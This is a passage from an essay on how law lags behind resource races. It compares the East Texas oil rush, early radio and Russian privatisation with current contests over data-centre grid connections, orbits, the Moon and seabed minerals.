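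| Lasting effect | Needless wells and trapped oil | Advantage for established stations | Concentrated ownership |

In East Texas the worst rule, the rule of capture, was in force from the first day. It rewarded haste, and so did the quota per well. A quicker legislature would have helped only if it had also chosen a better rule. The courts granted injunctions quickly but took a long time to reach final decisions, which suited anyone who wanted to keep pumping.

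Texas officials had conflicts of interest too. Governor Sterling had been president of Humble, one of the two largest firms on the field, and the general who commanded his troops had represented the Texas Company, now Texaco, before the legislature. Large firms generally wanted quotas and small ones fought them. Small firms won most of the lawsuits and got a quota rule that suited them, so neither side can have controlled the government completely.

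The Russian government transferred property quickly, and loans-for-shares took four months from decree to final auction. The bankers who gained from it had proposed it, and they later helped pay for Yeltsin's 1996 re-election campaign. Slow law contributed to what happened next, because minority shareholders had so little protection. But if the same officials had been able to legislate ten times faster, they would probably have sold the companies on much the same terms. This fits the worry that early winners might capture the legislature, and it suggests that capture can come before the rush as well as after it.

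In radio, the main problem was an old statute that Congress had not updated. Hoover's informal system had worked reasonably well until a judge ruled that the statute did not authorize it.

The cases also differ in whether the participants harmed one another. Each new well in East Texas lowered the price for every other producer, and each new transmitter interfered with somebody else's signal. By June 1932 about 90% of East Texas operators were asking for the quotas to return. Russian bankers who bought an oil company cheaply did no harm to one another and had good reason to prefer weak laws. A rush for solar land or orbital positions could follow either pattern. Satellite operators who crowd an orbit put each other at risk, so they might welcome a rule. Companies that buy up pasture for solar power only raise the price for later buyers, so early buyers would have little reason to ask for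 a limit.

The speed of the rush did not predict the result well in these cases. Radio stations spread across the dial in seven months, but Congress still prevented them from owning the frequencies. The oil rush lasted for years. The Russian auctions of late 1995 took less than two months and had the most lasting effect on ownership. An important difference is that the Russian buyers, unlike the broadcasters, received permanent title.

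The Yates field in west Texas gives a closer comparison. Companies discovered it in the 1920s, under the same rule of capture. Wells there cost only $15,000, so drilling should have been even more frantic than in East Texas. Yet Libecap and Wiggins found that its operators agreed on quotas within two months and kept daily output below 150,000 barrels, when the field could have produced millions. Only six firms had wells there at first, and one owned 71% of the wells. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, however, several large companies stayed out of the agreement and overproduction continued. If Libecap and Wiggins are right, the number of rivals mattered more than the speed of drilling, as the theory of contests would predict.

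Three cases cannot establish any of this firmly. They are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often governments act in time, as Norway did when it wrote its petroleum law before anyone had found oil there. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Russia, for example, was replacing its whole economic system, which neither American case involved.

None of these economies grew explosively, either. American output fell by roughly a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and Russian output by about 40% over the 1990s. Evidently, a new oil field or a sudden change in the rules is enough to start a wealth race without fast growth. But no legislature in these cases had to debate while the economy doubled. Even the quick response to the Zenith decision took ten months. If output doubled every year, it would grow by almost 80% in that time, as much as it grows in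 about twenty years at today's rate.

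## Electricity and land for data centres

Since about 2024, AI companies have competed for sites with enough electricity to run large data centres. This competition is the closest current example of the race in the argument, because the buyers expect AI to make such sites very valuable and governments are still writing the rules during construction. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than in 2025, a rate at which their spending would double about every 15 months, although the economy as a whole is still growing at its usual pace.

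Land is plentiful, but few places have enough spare power for a data centre the size of Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the cluster has 631 megawatts of computing capacity, which the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News compares to the electricity used by about half a million American homes.

### How a site gets connected

A developer who owns a field beside a power line still needs permission to draw power from it. The process varies between regions. In Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the grid, special rules apply to any site that wants more than 75 megawatts. A developer goes through roughly these steps:

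1. Request: the developer asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size by a certain date.
2. Fee and site: in Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, the Texas Legislature required a study fee of at least $100,000. The developer must also show control of the site. Under the draft rules, a deed, a five-year lease or an option to buy would be enough.
3. Study: engineers work out whether the grid can carry the extra load, and which lines or substations it would need.
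4. Security: a project waiting for its share of capacity posts $50,000 for each megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site.
5. Contract: the developer and the utility agree on who pays for the upgrades and how much power the site may draw. ERCOT then has to approve switching it on.

The interconnection queue is the list of requests still going through these steps. ERCOT used to study them one at a time. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* describes that system as built for 40 to 50 projects. ERCOT then received 225 new requests. ERCOT (2026) explained in a June fact sheet that each large new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, so engineers had to repeat those studies.

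Texas regulators approved a new method that month, under which ERCOT would study all eligible projects as a group, called Batch Zero, and assign each one a number of megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT planned to announce the amounts in spring 2027 and publish the final plan for new power lines that autumn.

### Why a place in the queue is worth holding

An early request can be valuable even if the developer has built nothing. Under the Batch Zero rules, many projects that had already completed their studies keep the capacity they received in them. Later projects share what remains, and some have to wait for another batch. This rewards haste, as Haddock's free football tickets do.

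A deposit deters speculation in grid connections mainly if the developer can lose it. Suppose an AI company would pay $200 million for a site with an approved 500-megawatt connection, and a developer spends $1 million on a land option and the study fee. On average, this pays off if the chance of approval and a sale is above 0.5%. Now suppose the developer must also put down a $25 million deposit for a year, and could earn 10% on that money elsewhere. If the deposit is always returned, it costs the developer $2.5 million in lost earnings, and the break-even chance rises to about 1.8%. If the developer would lose the whole deposit whenever the project failed, the break-even chance rises to about 13%.

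Companies also have a reason to file several grid connection requests for one data centre, because they can then build wherever approval comes first. Grid planners see each request as a separate data centre. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that industry experts suspect large electricity users of doing this. Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but not in other states.

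Connection requests that lead to nothing still take up engineers' time and delay real projects. A utility might also build lines for a data centre that never opens and leave its other customers to pay for them. Economists expect this kind of waste from a race. But these requests make grid capacity look more fully claimed than it is, since capacity becomes free again when developers withdraw.

In November 2026 the staff of the Texas utility commission proposed a standard contract that would make places in the queue harder to hoard. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, customers would face a minimum bill based on their contracted capacity, and ERCOT could reallocate that capacity in some circumstances. The staff also asked whether to ban customers from transferring the contract. A ban would hurt developers who hold a place only to sell it, but they might avoid it by selling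 the company that holds the contract.

### The Texas queue and the pause

By June 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking about 474 gigawatts of requests to connect to the grid, roughly 90% of them from data centres, its chief executive told a state senate committee (Vegas, *ERCOT Update*, 2026). That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, which was 91.1 gigawatts on 22 July 2026 (US Energy Information Administration, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, 2026).

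In September, ERCOT placed some of the projects in a top tier, whose capacity it would preserve, and others in a second tier, whose share depends on the group study. It excluded the rest from Batch Zero. The table lists National Law Review's figures for these groups beside counts of what was already approved or operating. Those counts deserve some caution because they come from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous site that compiles ERCOT's slides.

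| Texas, 2026 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| All requests in June | 474 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero in September | 302.2 |
| Second tier | 127.9 |
| Top tier | 66.4 |
| Approved to switch on by March | 9.0 |
| Operating in March | 3.9 |
| Record demand of the whole grid | 91.1 |

The three September groups add up to slightly more than the June total. If developers built everything in the top tier alone, it would need nearly three-quarters as much power as Texas has ever used at once. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

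*Large Load Update* (Henry 2026) reports that the queue grew from just under 72 gigawatts to over 200 in the eleven months to October 2025. Eight months later it had reached 474. Over the whole period it doubled about every seven months, which happens to match the growth in the number of wells in East Texas. But an application costs far less than a well, so the same growth rate represents much less commitment.

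Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed the AI industry to Texas, but he issued three orders against its data centres in less than four months. On 10 June he told regulators to make them pay the full cost of the infrastructure they needed. On 3 August he ordered an audit of all data centres in the queue before any more could go ahead. In response, ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day, and also paused its approvals for large data centres and cryptocurrency mines to switch on. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

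The audit covers power, water, noise and public subsidies. It must also collect information on who owns and controls each project, according to the press release *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Officials need this information to see whether one company is behind many requests, so the order may shorten the part of the regulatory lag that comes from being slow to notice a problem. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that some policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to slow growth.

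The pause on permits lasted eight weeks and may not have stopped all approvals. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, cites a report by two campaign groups that the environmental agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects, all intended to supply data centres, within days of the September order. The governor's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first data-centre permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

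The pause on grid connections has lasted longer, and it matters more for most projects because a permit to build does not entitle anyone to power from the grid. As of 28 November, ERCOT had given no public sign of lifting the pause. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had criticised his support for data centres. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until legislators could write stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January 2027. Data centres were only one issue in the election and may not have decided it, but both candidates evidently thought voters cared about them.

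### Federal orders, land and prices

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centres. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one meant to speed up permits. It covers, among others, projects with at least $500 million of committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new demand, and it directs departments to make suitable federal land available. The next day the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Because the government already owns this land, it can act faster than a private buyer. Leasing the land instead of selling it also lets the government keep ownership and charge rent.

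Rules for connecting to the grid have taken longer. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, to write rules for large users by the end of April 2026. FERC postponed its decision to June, and on 18 June it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. Texas's grid operator was not among them, because its grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

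The operators filed their proposals in November. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds that most of them are meant to keep other customers from paying for upgrades that a data centre needs. Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, would limit the cost shared by all customers in the region to $500,000 a megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. If a 500-megawatt data centre needed $100 million of upgrades, those customers would share $25 million and the data centre would pay the other $75 million. New England's operator would charge an exit fee and require data centres that want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies.

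PJM, whose grid runs from the East Coast to Chicago, proposed a combined study of new power stations and large users that would take 12 months, about half the current time. It would also connect customers earlier if they agree to cut their use within five minutes of being told to. A customer that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. PJM wants some of these changes to take effect in March 2027, but applications under the faster process would not open until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

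FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan in October (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had wanted to cut power first to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. This delay came from the division of powers between federal and state governments, so a faster FERC would have faced the same limit.

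The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive expect FERC's approach to fail, according to Mondaq's summary of their argument, *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026). They think data centres are too new, too large and too risky for institutions designed to regulate public utilities, and that grid operators have a stake in the outcome. They also find that developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections through off-grid power stations and deals such as the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If these alternatives are cheap enough, a place in the queue is worth less, and rules about the queue control less of what companies build.

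### Moratoriums in other places

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause will last until regulators finish new standards on energy, water and the environment, or for a year at most. Five weeks earlier, the Legislature had passed a bill that would impose a one-year moratorium on sites of 20 megawatts or more. Hochul's staff called the bill complicated, and she wanted to act sooner, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). She has until the end of 2026 to sign the bill, veto it or ask for changes.

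A group that represents Google, Meta and other technology companies warned that a one-year pause would encourage them to invest elsewhere. Their ability to do so limits what one state can do about a national contest. The objection is weaker if New Yorkers mainly want lower electricity bills and quieter neighbourhoods, because they may get both if a data centre moves to another state.

In April, Maine's legislature had become the first in any state to pass a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill that local people supported. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), an article critical of moratoriums, counted 15 states considering bans in July. It also cites a March Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities.

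Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped new data centres in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and allowed growth again a year later under tighter limits. Amsterdam still restricts construction because it is short of space and power. By July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, Denmark had announced plans to put new data centres last in line for grid connections. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had promised a law that would make large data centres supply or underwrite new power generation and use as little water as possible. Both measures were still plans then, so neither had ended the regulatory lag.

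These governments chose different ways to ration power. A moratorium stops every large project, regardless of merit. Denmark's list would give data centres only the power that other users don't need, and Australia would let a company go ahead if it could pay for extra supply. The Australian method suits a race better in one respect, because each buyer has to add to the supply instead of only claiming part of it.

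### The gas turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. xAI says this took 122 days. The local grid could not deliver enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without an air-pollution permit. In spring 2025, environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines there using aerial photographs they had commissioned.

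xAI's position was that the turbines were temporary and that it was complying with all applicable laws. Local officials had accepted that an exemption for movable engines covered such machines for up to 364 days. Opponents replied that together they formed a power station, which should have had a permit before it started. In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines began running, the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them. xAI had by then doubled the number of AI chips on the site from 100,000 to 200,000.

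The dispute moved on to a second site, Colossus 2, which draws power from turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and accused it of running turbines there without permits. It alleges that the pollution affects nearby majority-Black communities. xAI was contesting the case in July.

Air-pollution rules for power stations had existed for decades, but there was disagreement about whether an exemption for temporary equipment applied. In Bennett Moses's terms, the new use made it unclear how an old rule applied. xAI read the rule in its own favour and built at once. A more cautious rival would have applied for a permit and waited, and would have started later even if its reading of the law was correct.

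A penalty could still remove that advantage. The federal Clean Air Act allows civil penalties of about $124,000 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, which is little for a company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips. If a court counted 27 turbines as separate violations, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Late enforcement may therefore be a minor expense or a serious deterrent, depending on how many violations the court counts.

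### How far the law trailed

The lag depends heavily on when the clock starts. These estimates start with the first clear sign of the change or, for the federal rules, with a formal request to act:

| Case | Start | End | Lag | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas queue | Late 2024, under 72 gigawatts | August 2026, pause | About 20 months | Requests grew 6.6-fold |
| Federal grid rules | October 2025, Energy Department's request | March 2027, PJM's proposed date | 17 months | Big four's spending would grow 2.2-fold at the 2026 rate |
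| xAI's first turbines | Mid-2024 | July 2025, county permit | About a year | Chips on the site doubled |

The Texas lag is less than two months if measured from Abbott's order in June 2026. It is longer if the pause does not count as the end, because Batch Zero will assign no capacity before spring 2027. Senate Bill 6 also came between the two dates in the table, so the state had begun to respond long before the pause, but officials were still working out the rules the law required.

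All three lags are far shorter than the 79 months for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Most of the quick measures were orders to stop or wait, and permanent rules have taken longer to write everywhere. Governors could issue these orders because data centres already needed permits and grid connections, and an official can withhold a permit without first deciding on a permanent rule.

Law trailed construction, as expected under premise 4, and xAI's chips were running before the county had decided about the turbines. Yet the governments of Texas and New York stopped large projects within months of voters objecting, and grid operators have proposed rules that would make such projects pay for the upgrades they need. These responses came before most of the planned projects had been built. In March 2026, large users totalling only about 4 gigawatts were running in Texas, so nearly everything in the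 queue was still subject to any new rules. Similarly, most of the oil in East Texas was still in the ground when regulators caught up.

But a late pause can help whoever came first. New York had 148 data centres when its moratorium began, and a ban on large new rivals makes existing capacity more valuable. Projects in the top tier of the Texas queue have a similar advantage because they keep the capacity they received in earlier studies unless the audit disqualifies them. These advantages would probably fade as new power lines and power stations opened.

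The proposed charges would not prevent these gains either, because they are mostly meant to recover the cost of a connection rather than its market value. In the earlier example, a developer who paid for all the upgrades could still sell a scarce connection for far more than it had cost. An auction of grid capacity would bring that difference to the public, as Haddock's auction of land would, but neither the Texas rules nor the proposals to FERC seem to include one. Governments have focused mainly on how data centres affect electricity bills, water and noise, and have given little attention to who should profit from scarce grid connections.

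That also limits how reassuring the quick pauses are. People who live near data centres hear the turbines, electricity customers see their bills rise, and most of these people can vote. A company would give them much less to complain about if it bought empty pasture for later use, or if it claimed an orbit, where it would have no neighbours on the ground.

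## Orbits, the Moon and the seabed

No state owns the Moon, the asteroids, the orbits around the Earth or the seabed far from any coast. The argument should be strongest here, because a company that takes one of these has no seller to pay and few neighbours to complain. Yet states agreed on some basic rules long before anyone could use most of these resources. The Outer Space Treaty dates from 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea dates from 1982. But these treaties left gaps that companies and governments have now begun to use.

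### Orbits and radio frequencies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the international register of satellites' orbits and radio frequencies. An operator applies to its national regulator, which sends the ITU a filing of the planned orbits and frequencies. Operators who file later must avoid interfering with systems filed earlier. This works much like first possession, although the operator gets priority rather than ownership, and loses it if no satellite is working within seven years. In 2019 the ITU's members added deadlines for large constellations. An operator must have 10% of its satellites in place two years after the seven-year limit, half of them five years after it, and all of them seven years after it.

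Poorer countries objected to this system. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays over one point on the ground, and in 1976 several states on the equator claimed sovereignty over the parts of that orbit above their territory. Other states rejected the claim, but in 1988 the ITU's members reserved at least one position in the orbit for each country, in certain frequency bands. They have made no similar reservation in low orbits, where the large satellite constellations operate.

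Filing costs very little compared with building satellites, so operators can ask for far more than they will ever launch. In 2021, Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a start-up. The ITU deals only with radio interference, and no international body limits how much of an orbit one operator may fill. Friedman suggests in *Property Rights in Space* that property rights in the crowded geostationary orbit would give the owner of an unwanted satellite a reason to remove it and sell the position. That might well reduce the crowding, but unless governments auctioned the rights, whoever filed first would keep the money from the sale.

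On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit now. An FCC notice (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all of its star's energy. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, less than ten months later. In January it had been more cautious about Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Outlook Business's *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* (2026) reports that it approved 7,500 more satellites but postponed a decision on the rest of the much larger constellation SpaceX had requested.

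Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had all asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Their objections included the risk of collisions. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the FCC considered effects on the environment and astronomy to be outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers replied that no other licensing agency could take their concerns into account. Nobody has the authority to rule on these effects, so a faster FCC would not have solved the problem.

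The FCC's approval covers only backup radio links and the signals that control the satellites, which would exchange most of their data by laser, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must also submit more documents on debris before it can use some of the higher orbits.

SpaceX has to launch one of its million satellites by November 2033, 10% by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, the same intervals as in the ITU's rules. It can therefore hold the licence for seven years without launching any, although CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* reports that it expects to start as early as 2028. To meet the later deadlines, SpaceX would have to launch about 365 satellites a day between the 2035 and 2038 deadlines, and about 685 a day in the last two years.

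The licence doesn't reserve these orbits for SpaceX, and the FCC may license other companies. Smith counts nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American. Many of them will want the same orbits, which follow the line between day and night and get almost constant sunlight. Whoever fills those orbits first makes them more dangerous for latecomers, who would have to plan around the existing satellites.

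Such a position would be hard to keep. Starlink satellites last about five years, and at that rate a million satellites would need 200,000 replacements a year. An operator that stopped launching would lose its place within a few years, whereas a landowner can leave a field empty for decades and still own it. Cheap rockets would probably be a more lasting advantage than the orbits themselves.

### The Moon and asteroids

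Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. The treaty does not mention private ownership. Bennett's *Property Rights in a Vacuum* describes how the US Congress interpreted this silence as permission. Under a 2015 law, an American company that extracts material from the Moon or an asteroid owns that material and may sell it. The law also disclaims any American sovereignty over the place the material came from. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea.

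Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Dozens of countries, but not China or Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The stricter Moon Agreement of 1979 commits its members to share the benefits of lunar resources, but none of the three countries that have launched people into orbit has ratified it.

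Lawyers still disagree about whether a company can own land on the Moon. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires states to supervise them. A state that recognised a company's title to a crater would therefore arguably be appropriating the crater. An opinion article in the California Globe takes the opposite side and calls for "space squatters" to settle land that belongs to nobody. *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City*, an article by the campaign group Space Settlement Institute, proposes letting permanent settlements claim the territory around their bases and resell it.

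The comparison with fishing fails when the site itself is scarce. Near the Moon's south pole, a few ridges are in sunlight for most of the year and close to dark craters that contain ice. A company could build a power station on one of these ridges and leave no room for a rival, without claiming to own the ridge. The Artemis Accords also let operators announce safety zones around their equipment, where others should coordinate with them before doing anything that might interfere. These zones are meant to be temporary, but a company that never stopped operating could keep one for a very long time.

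Nobody is mining the Moon commercially yet. According to the Space Settlement Institute, Elon Musk announced in February 2026 that SpaceX would prioritize a lunar city, with an uncrewed landing as early as 2027, while Blue Origin paused its tourist flights to compete for lunar contracts. China plans a research station on the Moon. Musk has often missed his target dates, so there may be more time to agree on rules for the best sites than his schedule suggests.

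### The deep seabed

Companies are closest to claiming minerals on the deep seabed. The main target is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where potato-sized nodules on the seabed contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) manages it on behalf of 171 countries and the European Union.

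The Convention was designed to prevent a race in which the richest countries took everything. When a company from a developed country applies to explore an area, it can divide the area into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA then chooses one part to reserve, mainly for developing countries. The company has little reason to divide the area unfairly, because the ISA could reserve the better part.

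The ISA has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 but still has no mining code, the rules under which companies could extract minerals commercially. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru tried to force the ISA to finish the code, on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. It invoked a provision of a 1994 agreement that gives the ISA two years to do so once a member states that one of its companies intends to apply to mine. If the ISA misses the deadline, it must still consider an application, though members disagree about whether it could refuse. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. In July 2026 the members again failed to agree on one, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*, and more than 45 states now support a moratorium.

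In this case, delay helped protect the resource. Mining under the ISA requires its approval, and no company has yet applied. The oil companies in East Texas, by contrast, could pump until someone stopped them. A slow legislature is much less of a problem when nobody may take anything before it acts, but this protection works only if states accept the legislature's authority.

The United States never ratified the Convention. In 1980, while negotiations continued, Congress passed an interim law on seabed mining that remains in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up permits under it. NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. The next day, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for about 65,000 square kilometres,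 up from 25,000 in its earlier proposal. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that parts of this area are covered by ISA contracts held by the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

At least seven companies have submitted about a dozen applications by this route. Alberts and Alegría calculate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the American claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the international community has designated for mining there. Companies filed most of them within a year and a half, while the ISA has been issuing contracts for 25 years. Some American claims overlap one another, and others cover areas that the ISA reserves for developing countries. NOAA maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like navigation, but the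 ISA and the European Commission dispute this. A campaigner quoted in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) urged the ISA not to give the seabed to "whichever company can move fastest and push hardest".

At the start of December 2026, nobody had mined the seabed commercially. NOAA had certified one exploration application from The Metals Company, meaning it considered the firm capable and its plans adequate, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). An environmental review would follow. Van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, reports that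 a NOAA official promised in November that the first commercial permit would come within 12 months.

Seabed closer to shore has attracted much less interest. On 19 November the US government auctioned mineral leases on two areas off American Samoa, together almost the size of England. Van Dyke, in *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*, reports that only one company bid and that it won both for the minimum price of $3 million each. It paid about 19 cents an acre for 20 years of exclusive rights, and will owe royalties of 2% for the first five years of production and 5% afterwards. The nodules there seem poorer than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, so the low price may be fair. But the sale shows a weakness of Haddock's proposal to auction unclaimed land. If a state holds the auction before anyone knows what the resource is worth, a single bidder may get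 it for almost nothing. Royalties make up for only part of that loss, and the rates here are low.

American officials have acted quickly on the seabed and orbits. NOAA revised its rules nine months after the president's order, and the FCC took about the same time to approve SpaceX's satellites. Governments have been much slower to agree on who should share in the gains.

### Could space make a lead permanent?

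Most of these claims are small compared with the resources farther out. Almost all of the Sun's energy, for example, misses the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the Earth intercepts around two-billionths of the Sun's output, but the true share is about one part in 2.2 billion, so they may have meant one two-billionth. To calculate the share, divide the area of a disc with the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, by the area of a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun.

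MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that many materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant on asteroids, moons and other planets. Industry in space could therefore eventually become far larger than industry on Earth. A country that took most of these resources could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer in absolute terms, so other countries might see no clear moment at which to resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clear international law would help by making a grab for resources an obvious violation, so that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

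In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers two ways countries might divide space resources. If countries took resources in proportion to their output on Earth, the leader's share would not increase, but a temporary lead could become permanent. If the leader took nearly everything, its lead would also grow.

For example, suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and space adds another 900. If the leader takes 60% of the new resources, it ends up with 600 of the 1,000 units, the same share as before. If it takes 90%, it ends up with 870, or 87%. Now suppose other countries copy its technology and its output on Earth falls to 25, while the world total stays at 100. Without space resources, its share would be 25%. With 60% of them, it would still have 565 of the 1,000 units, or about 57%, and with 90% it would have about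 84%.

Davidson does not try to settle which kind of taking would occur. He thinks other countries might insist on their shares if they saw that the leader would otherwise become strong enough to dominate them. The leader might reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty, if it could make the promise credible. He deliberately leaves out military intervention, a large omission for this question.

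**Launch costs.** The country with the cheapest rockets has a large advantage at first. Launching a million one-tonne satellites would cost $2 trillion at $2,000 a kilogram, roughly the lowest price today, and $100 billion at $100 a kilogram. Access to space is already far from proportional to economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, but SpaceX alone has recently launched most of the mass that reaches orbit. Its next rocket, Starship, is still unreliable. In a recent test, SpaceX caught the returning ship but the booster exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times. Launch costs would matter less once machines could build more machines from lunar or asteroid material, because only the first factories would have to be launched from Earth.

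The result of a race for resources in space would depend on how long the leader's head start was compared with the doubling time of its industry there. Suppose two equally large countries send equally large factories into space, one a year after the other. If both industries double every D years until they have used everything within reach, the leader's industry will remain 2^(1/D) times as large as the follower's during that growth.

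| Doubling time in space | Leader's final share after a one-year head start |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% |
| 1 year | 67% |
| 3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

The countries start equal, so a proportional split would give each half. The result is close to proportional if industry doubles every five years and close to winner-takes-all if it doubles every month. So Davidson's two cases may be opposite ends of one range. The follower could do better if it copied the leader's designs and grew faster, or worse if the leader obstructed it.

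The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long lawmakers would have. Humans use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, so the Sun's whole output is about 22 trillion times what humans use, or a little over 44 doublings. An industry that began at today's level of energy use and doubled every year would use all of it in about 44 years. Ten years before the end, 99.9% of the Sun's energy would still be unused. A treaty that took a decade to negotiate could therefore still cover nearly everything, although by then a dominant country might refuse to sign. With monthly doublings, the industry would need less than four years, and the last 99.9% would be used up in ten months. Both figures assume, as Davidson does, that there is enough raw material to build the collectors.

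But companies could claim resources much faster than they could build on them. If courts accepted landing a small probe on an asteroid as grounds for claiming it, the race might be over before any industry existed. The ban on national appropriation weakens such claims, which is a good reason to keep the ban.

**Rivals' power to object.** Objections through official channels have not achieved much so far. The FCC rejected the petitions against SpaceX, and NOAA is continuing despite the ISA's protests. But other countries have practical ways to resist. The Metals Company is still looking for places to process its nodules, including plants overseas, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). A government that considered the nodules unlawfully taken could bar plants on its territory from accepting them. Orbital data centres need customers and usually radio links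 on the ground, and each country controls radio use within its borders.

States could also use force. China, Russia, India and the United States have all destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests. Attacking a large constellation would create debris that harmed everyone, but a country that expected to be dominated permanently might be desperate enough to do it. These pressures make it harder for the leader to take everything while its space industry depends on factories, customers and owners on Earth. They would weaken once that industry could supply and defend itself.

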